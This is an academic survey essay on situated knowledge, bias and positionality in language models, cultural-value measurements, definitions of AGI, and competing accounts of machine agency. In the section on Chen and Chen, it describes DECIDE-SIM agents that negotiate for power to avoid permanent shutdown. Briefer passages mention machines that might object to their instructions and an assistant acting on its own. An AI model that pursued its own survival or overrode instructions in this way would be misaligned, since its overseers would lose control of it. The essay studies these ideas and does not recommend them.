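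Haraway's argument starts from eyesight, which people often use as a model of detached knowledge. Every eye selects and processes what it sees. A dog has few cells for colour vision and a large area of its brain for smell. Technicians make the familiar photographs of the planets by reassembling and colouring digital signals from space probes. These photographs can be accurate, but they depend on particular instruments and choices. Haraway calls the pretence of seeing without such selection and processing "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". It hides a position, usually that of people whose circumstances are treated as normal. A medical textbook does this if it describes how a sign of illness looks on pale skin without mentioning skin colour.

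Haraway next rejects relativism, the view that all positions are equally good. She describes it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". In her view, people who claim to have no position and people who endorse every position both avoid responsibility, because neither can be asked to defend a particular one.

Haraway concludes that objectivity comes from partial views whose holders say where they stand and answer for what they report. Similarly, two surveyors can locate a distant tower by combining their compass bearings, but only if each has recorded where they were standing. On her view, some accounts can still be better than others. If one surveyor misreads the compass, the other can discover the mistake because both positions are on record.

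Haraway adds that people with little power often see better than those above them, because they are less likely to mistake the dominant view for a neutral one. This is the weakest part of the argument. She warns against romanticising such people and says their views need as much scrutiny as anyone's. Whether the claim holds also seems to depend on the question. A night nurse probably knows more than the hospital's director about how the rota affects nurses, but less about the budget.

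### Common sense according to the builders of Cyc

The philosopher Alison Adam applied feminist theories of knowledge to AI in her book *Artificial Knowing* (1998). One of her main examples was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Earlier expert systems combined facts about a field such as medicine with rules for drawing conclusions, and they failed unpredictably at the edges of their field. Lenat thought they lacked common sense, so his engineers set out to write it down, one fact at a time.

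In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, Keyes and Creel (2022) return to Adam's analysis of Cyc. One of Cyc's entries stated that a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. The engineers labelled this "knowledge" rather than "belief" because they considered it uncontroversial. Adam objected that the driver's age, race and gender, and the type of car, also affect the chance of a ticket. Cyc could store rival theories side by side, but its builders did this only for theories they considered of similar intellectual standing, as in economics. Elsewhere, when two views conflicted, at least one had to be labelled a belief, typically the minority's. The builders did acknowledge that the contents reflected their own beliefs, naming them "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

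In the speeding example, the builders left out variables that they had little occasion to notice. A statistician of any background could check this by comparing ticket records. The example does not show that drivers of different races live in different realities, so it supports Haraway's version of the argument better than the relativist one. But it is only one entry in Cyc, which also contained facts such as the relation between metres and kilometres.

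Adam made a similar criticism of Soar, a problem-solving program started by Allen Newell. Its strategies came from studies of young male students at one American college solving problems alone in a laboratory. The researchers treated the results as a model of human thought, but they had no evidence about whether other people solve problems differently.

Adam also proposed alternatives. Where existing legal advice programs predicted whether a case would succeed, hers would show an injured woman past cases like her own and let her decide whether to proceed. She proposed a language program modelled on how women repair misunderstandings in conversation. She acknowledged that this model too reflected a partial viewpoint, because it was white, middle-class and Anglo-American, and would probably not fit even the speech of Jewish New Yorkers.

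Engineers don't enter common sense by hand in machine learning, but Keyes and Creel argue that these systems still favor some people's knowledge, because their data come from sources such as Wikipedia and web crawls that reflect some people more than others. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that an image search for "business attire" returned only white men in suits. Collecting more varied data is only part of a remedy. When technology companies responded to complaints about bias in facial recognition by adding more diverse faces, they brought more people under surveillance without asking whether those people wanted it.

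Keyes and Creel prefer designs that show several perspectives or leave people in control of their data. In one example, nine out of ten results in a search for papers on climate change come from North America and Western Europe, while a reordered list includes at least four regions in its top ten. In federated learning, a shared model learns from data that stay on people's own devices, and one variant lets participants choose what the model should learn. Keyes and Creel concede that such designs do not change which data exist or whose word society trusts. Variety is also worth less in some tasks than in others, and they accept that a diagnostic system that deliberately failed to recommend the most likely condition would deserve to be abandoned.

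### From "bias" to "positionality"

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that "biased", the usual criticism of language models, is the wrong word, because bias is a deviation from some standard. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is biased. If the law forbids lenders from considering race, an auditor can change the race on a loan application and see whether the decision changes. But no law or measurement specifies an unbiased explanation of a strike or an unbiased wedding speech, so calling a language model's version biased wrongly implies that someone could write a neutral one. The paper cites a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

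One proposal is to describe AI systems in terms of "positionality", a term from feminist research, where scholars state how they stand in relation to the people they study. The term implies that every text comes from a position that others can identify and contest. A language model's position builds up in layers, each inheriting material from the one below.

| Layer | Who shapes it | An effect on the result |
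|---|---|---|
| Corpus (the training texts) | People who collect and filter the texts | A filter meant to remove harmful pages from one large web collection also removed African-American English and LGBTQ texts |
| Tuning | Raters, and staff who write the principles for good answers | Models learn one conception of a good answer, though they often depart from the written principles |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The company offering the product | Most platforms tell the model to conceal these instructions, so users cannot inspect them |
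| Application | Developers who add data, tools and an interface | A confident presentation makes people rely on an answer more, whether or not it is accurate |
| Conversation | The user | A request for a persona changes the answers, sometimes with the old persona showing through |

For each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish who made it, what its makers intended, and what the system then does. The distinction matters for the filter in the first row, whose makers were trying to prevent harm. The layers also help assign responsibility. If a hospital's assistant consistently underrates the pain of certain patients, the cause might be the medical texts, the raters, or the hospital's own instruction to limit painkillers. The hospital itself can correct only the instruction.

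Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a language model has no life from which to speak, and the second is that scholars developed the concept for people whom others wrongly disbelieved. They reply that users treat a model's output as speech and tend to trust it too much. Describing the model's position is a way to question that trust, and doesn't require regarding the model as a person.

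The argument works well for open-ended writing, but it should not be extended to everything a language model does. If changing only a patient's race in a record changes the recommended dose, and race has no medical bearing on it, "bias" is the right word and a stronger criticism than "situated". The concept also does not establish which position a model has or how far it is from anyone else's, so researchers have to measure both.

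### Neuman's "view from everywhere"

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might have every position, whereas developers often present their models as having none. Neuman begins with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics replied that people cannot forget who they are. A language model has no class or childhood to forget, and it has learned from texts by and about a vast range of people. It might therefore approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than setting them aside, as Rawls proposed.

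Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists four reasons why a model's answers might sound fair. The model might reason impartially, average the opinions in its training data, or repeat the outlook of educated, English-speaking institutions, or its developers might have rewarded it for using the language of fairness and inclusion. To tell these explanations apart, Neuman suggests describing imaginary groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and opportunities, and asking the model to choose a policy. Researchers would then attach familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" to the same facts. If the choice changed, the model would be responding to the labels.

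Murray-Rust and colleagues object that this "everywhere" comes from one corpus, one group of raters and one company's instructions. They call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman accepts most of these premises. Wealthy and literate people wrote more of the surviving texts, outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups, and training does not give all texts equal weight. Developers could adjust the weights, but Neuman sees no neutral way to decide whether to weight people by number, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion.

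That concession seems to me to rule out the strong reading of the phrase, because a sum of viewpoints depends on how much weight each one gets. Haraway had already warned against wholes made by adding up partial views. An average can also misrepresent everyone, as when half a population rates a practice 1 out of 10, the other half rates it 10, and the average is 5.5.

A model could still be a useful adviser without being neutral, because it can describe more moral traditions than any single adviser knows, and a conventional chatbot has no money at stake when it compares two tax policies.

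### What surveys find

Researchers measure a model's viewpoint mainly by asking it questions from international surveys. Many use a map that places countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's models ten such questions in 2024 and found that the answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

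*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expression half, including three Chinese models from the Qwen family. A model made for Arabic speakers refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be placed. Every question was in English, so the test can't show where the models would fall if asked in Arabic or Chinese.

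The exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from its usual one in 25 of 29 rewordings. In 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%), the variation from rewording and random sampling was larger than the variation between models.

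This last figure is a good reason to distrust rankings of models by culture. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the models share a Western lean, because Nguyen and Ahmad compare the noise with differences between models. If all the models lean the same way, those differences will be small even when the lean is large.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether giving a model information about a country brings its answers closer to those of people there. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and thirteen combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Egypt to French in Canada. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1. With a plain question in English, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much four other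 prompts reduced the gap, so a negative number means the answers moved further from the survey responses.

| Model | Question in the local language | User said to be from the country | Model told to answer as a person from the country | Model told to predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
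| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three prompts that named the country did about equally well. But prediction closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and Gemini gave a usable answer only 79% of the time. The fit improved most on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

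No model could close the gap entirely, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare a single answer with a whole population's responses. If 62% of people choose one option from an unordered list, a model that picks that option still has a gap of 0.38, because its answer cannot represent the other 38%.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) avoided this problem by asking models to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. They compared the estimates of four newer models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) with surveys of 40 countries conducted between about 1999 and 2023. When the prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close to its most recent position on the map.

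The models were much worse at tracking change. Their picture of a country tended to be several years out of date. They captured only part of the change that the surveys recorded, and they showed change where there had been little. They also rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country moves one way and then back, though this finding rests on at most seven clear cases in the surveys. A hospital that relied on such a model might be roughly right about the beliefs of a patient's country but wrong about how young people's beliefs there had shifted.

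The language of a question also affects the answer, in ways that are hard to predict. *Clash of Languages* (2026), one of the broadest tests, covers sixteen languages and fourteen political topics, and finds that the point a model treats as neutral moves with the language of the prompt. No language has a fixed lean, because two languages that diverge on one topic may converge or change sides on another. The shifts had no detectable relation to the values of each language's speakers in the World Values Survey, although a test with only sixteen languages could easily miss one. A question asked in Hindi may therefore get a different answer from the same question in English, without that answer being any closer to Indian values. Daryani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that naming a country works better when its language is well represented in the training data, so this remedy may be least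 effective where it is most needed.

### Does prompting answer the critique?

These results show that a model can express more than one viewpoint. A person who could estimate public opinion in 40 countries as well as the models in Daryani and colleagues' study would seem remarkably well informed. This ability is evidence for human-range generality, as is the related ability to explain views one doesn't hold.

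The default still matters, because most people who ask a question don't specify a viewpoint, and many wouldn't know which one to specify. A correct national average can also mislead about an individual. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital's assistant that a patient comes from Jordan. The assistant may accurately predict what most Jordanians say about religion and family, but this patient may disagree with them, so the nurse would do better to ask the patient.

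Neuman distinguishes three levels at which a model might imitate a group. It can use the group's vocabulary, match the group's average answers, or reproduce how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree among themselves. Only the third would justify treating the model as a serious simulation of the group's moral reasoning. The studies of national values mostly test whether a model matches a group's average answers.

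Haraway asked for answerability, which a prompt also cannot provide. Neuman agrees that a government that asks a model what a community thinks has not consulted the community, and calls the practice "technocratic ventriloquism". Institutions can provide some answerability. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Te Hiku Media, which builds Māori language models from a corpus that the community governs. A hospital could name someone responsible for its assistant's instructions and give patients a way to challenge them. The assistant's answers would still reflect a partial viewpoint, but people outside the company that built it would have some control over the consequences.

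### Value choices in definitions of AGI

Viewpoints also shape the definitions people use to judge machines. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI includes a judgement about what is worth doing. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept. Like "health", it both describes and evaluates, so people who call a machine's behaviour intelligent are partly approving of it.

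They find these judgements in definitions that seem purely technical. Morris and co-authors leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although a physical task is no harder to test than a mental one. The engineer Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. In 2023, two prominent researchers wrote that language models had already achieved the "most important parts" of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy, which an accountant might have ranked higher.

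Legg and Hutter's definition counts an agent as intelligent if it achieves goals, whatever the goals are, so an agent whose only goal was making paperclips could score very highly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Developers who adopted that definition might build machines that could object to their instructions, and people will disagree about whether they want such machines. Most definitions also apply to one agent at a time, although people often solve problems in groups.

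Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value choices, but want the people who make them to say so and more of the people affected to take part. The demand is reasonable, but it leaves many claims about AI intact. Once someone has chosen the tasks and the standard, whether a system meets the standard is a factual question, just as the inflation rate is once statisticians have chosen the goods. The value choice still affects what the result means to people who would have picked other tasks.

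One of their suggestions would also improve the definitions scientifically. Whether a machine must think like a human to achieve what people achieve is an open empirical question, so a definition should not settle it in advance.

### Is AI one thing?

Suchman later criticized the word "AI" itself. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) observes that people argue fiercely about whether AI is dangerous or overrated while taking for granted that it is a single thing. She warns that critics who accept this assumption help to keep the category in place. In a passage quoted by the writer Stephen Downes, she says that the term's "strategic vagueness" serves its promoters, because people who are unsure what it refers to tend to assume that somebody else knows.

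The term "AI" covers a wide range of things. Bender (2026) lists systems that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) study the public statements of influential technology commentators and treat "AI" as a political concept that mobilises people.

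Suchman recommends studying particular systems in the places where they operate. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she points out that robots succeed in warehouses largely because people have arranged the building to suit them and do what the robots can't. She also discusses armies that want a "God's eye" view of the battlefield. Their sensors produce ambiguous signals, and faster automatic processing leaves less time to ask where the data came from and who interpreted them. More sensors would show an army more of the battlefield, but could make a mistaken interpretation look better supported than it is.

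Her objection is a good defence against careless inference. The success of a protein-folding program is hardly evidence that a chatbot can plan a rota, even though newspapers call both AI. But the objection has less force against claims about one named system. A single language model can now translate, write software and describe photographs, which used to require separate programs, so a particular system can have broad abilities. People can debate whether it has human-range generality without using the word "AI".

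### Theorems and working programs

The best reply to the situated-knowledge account is that the correctness of some results doesn't depend on who produced them. A proof is valid or invalid whatever its author's nationality, and a program that sorts a list correctly in Lima will also do so in Lagos. When a language model proves an open conjecture and a computer checks every step, the cultural origin of the model's training texts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. If general intelligence consists in producing such results, it seems pointless to ask whose knowledge the machine carries.

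Haraway does not deny that such results exist. She complains that opponents of science caricature physics and mathematics as simple, exact knowledge, and she wants reliable accounts that are more than moves in a power struggle. In the exact sciences, her argument applies to decisions that a proof does not settle: which problems deserve effort, which formal definitions represent the things people care about, and what to do with the answers.

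A scheduling program may satisfy every rule that a hospital has written down and pass every test, even though the rules rest on the assumption that no nurse has to collect a child at six o'clock. Running the program again will not reveal this assumption, but the nurses could point it out at once.

Cyc's database contained some facts that hold for everyone, such as the number of metres in a kilometre, and some generalisations that don't, such as the rule about speeding tickets, which did not hold equally for every driver. The situated critique barely applies to a machine that checks proofs, but it is a serious objection to one that advises on a patient's pain or decides which relative should speak for the family. Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a model's viewpoint suits the people it advises, and a Western lean in its survey answers is no reason to doubt its proofs.

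## Other conceptions of machine cognition: living agents, cultural technologies and collectives

Even if intelligence depends on circumstances, we still have to decide which thing is intelligent. When a hospital's AI assistant helps a nurse spot an infection, the credit might belong to the nurse, the assistant, the thousands of people whose writing it was trained on, or the ward as a whole. Legg and Hutter's framework allows any of these to be the agent, but other theorists think the choice matters a great deal. Enactive theorists reserve agency for beings that maintain themselves, some social scientists class language models as cultural technologies, alongside writing and markets, and others look for intelligence in groups of people and machines.

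### Agents that keep themselves alive

Enactive theories, which became widely known through Varela, Thompson and Rosch's *The Embodied Mind* (1991), tie cognition to the activity of a living body. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone else cares. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors used this idea to define agency. They found that existing definitions shared the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and derived three conditions from it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) illustrate these conditions in *Transforming Agency* with a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

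The bacterium has individuality because its metabolism makes its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. This self-production also gives it norms. Sugar is good for it because sugar sustains the metabolism, and poison is bad because poison breaks the metabolism down. The bacterium is the source of its own behaviour when it swims towards the sugar, but not when a current carries it there, even though it benefits either way. People also meet these conditions at a second level. A person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, such as being a philosopher, which gives the person standards beyond survival.

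Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model lacks individuality and norms of its own. Engineers build and maintain it, nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence, and developers choose the standard it is trained to meet. It is only partly the source of its behaviour because it responds only when prompted, although a model that takes its own earlier output as input and uses tools does steer itself to some extent. They call such a model a "library-that-talks". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned from the equivalent of about two million books, which is roughly what 4,000 people together might read in their lifetimes. A language model's sentences look purposeful because people wrote the originals for a purpose, and users imagine a speaker behind them.

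*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) draws the stronger conclusion that AGI is impossible within the current framework of AI research, however large the models become. It argues that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, whereas an organism's physical and code-like parts are thoroughly integrated. The conclusion also requires the premise that broad ability depends on an organism's kind of agency. But human-range generality is about what a system can do, and models can now do far more than before without having become any more like organisms.

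Barandiaran and Almendros derive a prediction from the enactive account, so behaviour can count as evidence against the account. A system without norms of its own should not detect its mistakes unless somebody asks it to check, so its errors should accumulate when nobody supervises it. They imagine a model that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Agents that correct their own code have since made this prediction less plausible. The models that Epoch AI tested did worse on open-ended tasks, as an enactivist would expect of systems that need others to define failure for them. But it is also harder to give models useful feedback on such tasks during training, which would explain the result equally well.

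### Whether a machine could have something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that a natural language is not a complete thing whose essentials a model could capture. They hold that linguistic agency requires embodiment, participation with others, and precariousness, which means that the activity could fail and its failure would matter to the speaker.

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turned these three requirements into tests for artificial systems. For example, a simulated body passes if its condition limits what the system can do and the effects of its actions carry over to later encounters. Here are some of their verdicts.

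| Kind of system | Embodiment | Participation in language | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations | No | No | No |
| Assistant with a lasting memory of its user | No | Yes | No |
| News recommender that learns from clicks | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that carries out verbal instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated agents that negotiate for the power they need to keep running | Yes | Yes | Yes |

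The last row describes DECIDE-SIM, one of six existing systems that pass all three tests. Each of its four language-model agents loses power every turn and shuts down permanently at zero, but the agents can negotiate transfers. Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. Its choice of words affected its future survival when damage to its simulated body carried over between encounters, but not when the researchers reset the body, even though its words still influenced the partner. The result follows largely from the design, but it shows that engineers can build the requirements separately and check what each contributes.

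The tests are generous, since they count a recommender's choice of news stories as a linguistic act and don't require a system to produce itself. In DECIDE-SIM, the designers decided that zero power means shutdown, so a follower of Barandiaran could say that the agents' norms still come from outside. If the essential enactive requirements are only a history and something to lose, an ordinary language model could become an agent in the right simulation, but if agents must produce themselves, only something like artificial life would qualify.

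Biologists have given enactivists reason to reconsider self-production. Reynolds and Baedke argue in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement* (2025) that research on metabolism and on the microbes in animal bodies seems to emphasise dependence and symbiosis more than autonomy. If people rely on bacteria that their bodies did not make, reliance on outside help cannot by itself disqualify a machine. The difference is still large, because a body constantly repairs itself, while a language model does nothing to maintain the computers it runs on.

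### The case for machine agency

Defenders of machine agency usually start from what a system does. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes agency as a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. Only a minimal form of goal-directedness is essential. A system has it if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them when disturbed, so that describing it as pursuing those states helps predict its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because it does not keep seeking any state.

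On Dung's account, a language model without tools lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and it lacks efficacy because somebody else has to act on its text. A hospital assistant that could change the rota directly would have more efficacy. Low efficacy does not rule out agency, since Dung also gives a low efficacy score to people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes.

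Dung argues that agency should not depend on biological material, because then a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a person could not be an agent. An enactivist could reply that such a machine would also have to maintain itself, since that is part of how a person functions. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares AI systems to a courtroom recording, which can produce the same words as a witness although only the witness is subject to norms of testimony. The comparison is weak because a language model, unlike a recording, can answer new questions under cross-examination. The paper's better argument is that AI systems stop resembling agents in novel contexts, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict, which experiments can test.

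*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it even if it has none. A model might assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to treat either statement as authoritative. The objection does little to undermine Dung's account of minimal agency, which requires only stable patterns of behaviour. It is more serious for the claim that a model acts for reasons, because Dung thinks this may require an ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

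The law already recognises agents that are not alive. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations and states have legal agency without consciousness, because this status helps people make long-term contracts and assign liability. The example shows that people can organise much of their lives around artificial agents without settling whether those agents have norms of their own in the enactive sense.

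### Language models as cultural and social technologies

The talking library resembles an account that other researchers reached by studying institutions. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this account, people are the intelligent agents, and a language model is a way to use what other people know. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind.

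Farrell and colleagues use the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices to explain how such a technology can organise knowledge that no single user has. Suppose a drought ruins the wheat harvest in one country. The price of flour rises, and a baker elsewhere who has heard nothing about the drought buys less. Farmers, shippers and millers each knew part of the situation, but the baker needs to know only the price. Election results and government statistics likewise condense what millions of people want or know into something others can act on.

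A language model does something similar with text. In training, it picks up patterns from more documents than anyone could read, and it then combines those patterns to respond to a prompt. Someone who asks for a cover letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers. The model may also connect ideas from distant fields in a way that no individual has noticed. The history of AI gives this account some support. The literary scholar Ted Underwood observes that the rapid progress of the past decade came from imitating vast collections of text and images, not from first discovering a core of intelligence that made particular skills possible.

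Prices and statistics are useful because they leave out detail, but the omissions can do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few variables while instability built up in the housing market. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add that simplifications often favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it at a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had supplied the grain. Haraway's questions about whose viewpoint counts as neutral also apply to grading schemes.

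The account predicts that models will do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones, because training rewards good performance on average. Reliable success in situations unlike the training data would count against the account. For institutions, it predicts that people will try to manipulate what the models read. When China's leaders began to judge provincial officials by economic growth, the officials found ways to distort the figures, and they would have the same incentive if their superiors relied on a model's reports.

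### When the technology acts and discovers

Current systems carry out long tasks on their own and find new results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. Farrell and colleagues expect models to reveal patterns that no person has seen, so a new result alone does not refute their account. But they also describe models as summaries of human-made information that have "no conception of truth and falsity", which is harder to reconcile with a model finding a valid proof.

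James Evans, another of the four co-authors, has since described evidence that models rewarded only for accurate reasoning start to question and check their own steps, although nobody trained them to do so. Such training changes a model according to whether its answers were right. The texts it first learned from did not contain that information, so the trained model is more than a summary of them.

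Farrell and colleagues also distinguish intelligent agents, such as people and other animals, by their ability to perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and design new goals. Frieder's game-playing agents do most of this on a small scale, but they do not decide for themselves to play. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could someday have all these abilities, because human brains do. So their denial that large models are agents is partly a factual claim about the models of early 2025, and some of it is now out of date. Farrell and Shalizi make a stronger claim, that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If so, no improvement in performance could make that description correct, which is hard to defend unless the claim depends entirely on the word "self-motivated".

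The rest of the account does not depend on denying that models are agents. A tax office can reach decisions that no single official made, and researchers can study whom its forms favour without first deciding whether it has a mind. They can study a language model that sorts benefit claims in the same way, because somebody chose its categories and some claimants will fit them better than others.

### Intelligence as a property of groups

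In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) locate intelligence in groups. They deny that it is a single quantity that must be above or below the human level, partly because human intelligence is already collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". On this view, the cognitive system is the group together with its records and rules, and a language model is both a compressed record of what earlier groups said and a possible member of new ones. Evans and colleagues call a mixed group of people and AI a "centaur", which might be one person directing many AI agents or one model serving many people.

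They also find something like a group inside individual models. Evans and other researchers studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often reads like a debate, with different voices that raise objections, check claims and reconcile their views. The researchers strengthened this pattern to test its effect, and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. This is good evidence that internal debate helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains several thinkers, because one person can also argue both sides of a question.

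If Evans and colleagues are right, better organisation should improve AI systems, as better models do. They recommend drawing on a century of research on human teams, including work on hierarchy, division of labour and constructive conflict. An agent facing a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy a different part of the problem, and combine the results. They would also apply this approach to safety. Developers currently train models largely through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child and consider unworkable for billions of agents. They propose roles and checks like those of courts and markets, so that a labour department's AI could, for example, audit a company's hiring algorithm.

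The account would lose much of its appeal if a single model regularly did as well as an organised group that used the same amount of computing. Groups of copies are a particular concern because they may share blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous prescription one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would.

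Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to doubt that language-model agents can be dependable members of a group. We must be able to pick an agent out from its surroundings and recognise it later. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, change its behaviour after a slight rewording, and keep no record of earlier exchanges unless other software supplies one. Corporations, like language models, have no body, but the law and other stable institutions give them a lasting identity.

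Evans and colleagues think that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever occupies them. This answers part of the objection, since a ward can also keep working when its night nurse is replaced. But the person or machine in a role still has to meet its demands. A judge who forgot the morning's testimony, or ruled differently when a lawyer rephrased a question, would not be doing the job. Anyone who wants to give these agents roles therefore has good reason to measure their stability before, during and after deployment, as Perrier and Bennett recommend.

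Aizawa raised a different problem at the Santa Fe workshop. As Millhouse and colleagues report, he argued that if we call the interactions between a thinker and its surroundings cognition, we lose sight of what each contributes. Another participant mentioned that patients with locked-in syndrome have written books by blinking. Someone else recorded the blinks, but the patient composed the book. Similarly, the grain accounts may have done no thinking, even if they achieved more than the scribe could. Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligent". Legg and Hutter's measure is based only on what a system achieves, so it could be used to score the accounting system. Aizawa reserves "cognition" for computation on representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone else's interpretation, which excludes marks on a clay tablet.

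### Where the three accounts conflict

Suppose the hospital's assistant compares records from several wards overnight, finds that infections follow the use of one batch of catheters, and withdraws the batch. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that it performed an operation rather than an action, because the infections matter to the patients and staff but not to the assistant. Farrell and Shalizi would stress that it combined what many nurses had written down, and would ask which infections went unrecorded. Evans and colleagues would say that the hospital discovered the fault, and that the assistant was as much a part of the hospital as an infection-control nurse would have been.

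The enactive and collective accounts disagree most directly about whether the assistant can be a full member of the group. Evans and colleagues require only that a member fill its role, whereas an enactivist would say that assigning a machine a role cannot give it norms of its own. However, Barandiaran and Almendros do think language models can change human agency. They use "midtended" for cases in which a model helps form a person's intention instead of only helping carry it out. For example, a nurse who begins a sentence in a care plan and accepts the ending a model suggests may not have had a complete plan in mind beforehand.

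The cultural and collective accounts share a co-author, but they conflict. Farrell and Shalizi say that markets, bureaucracies and current AI lack anything we could reasonably call intentionality, though people often treat them as agents. Evans and colleagues write that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency". The two statements are compatible if collective agency means only that many people's actions fit together. But Evans and colleagues also expect future intelligence to come from interactions among "socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological, whereas Farrell and Shalizi do not think language models are developing into minds.

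A collective account of human achievement need not include machines in the collective. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, credit science and technology to communities of knowledge that written language made possible. They also think the greatest human accomplishments require invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots lack embodiment and apparently lack awareness. They find all four in many other animals, which lack only complex language.

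### How much depends on the situated critique

The enactive account depends on the situated critique more than the others do, because it explains cognition through a particular body and its relation to its surroundings. But the critique does not imply the enactive account. Suchman could explain the photocopier users' confusion without mentioning metabolism. Miracchi's argument for embodied reasoning does not require the reasoner to be alive either. She compared thinking to the control of body temperature, which involves many mechanisms that respond to the environment, none sufficient alone. A robot could have such mechanisms without producing its own parts.

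The cultural-technology account does not depend on the critique. Farrell and Shalizi base much of their version on the work of Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the best-known attack on situated action. Simon thought that people build institutions to simplify a world too complicated for their limited minds. This could be true even if no knowledge depended on the knower's position. A follower of Haraway has an extra reason to ask who designed the simplifications, but the Chicago farmers did not need a theory of knowledge to see that the grading scheme was costing them money.

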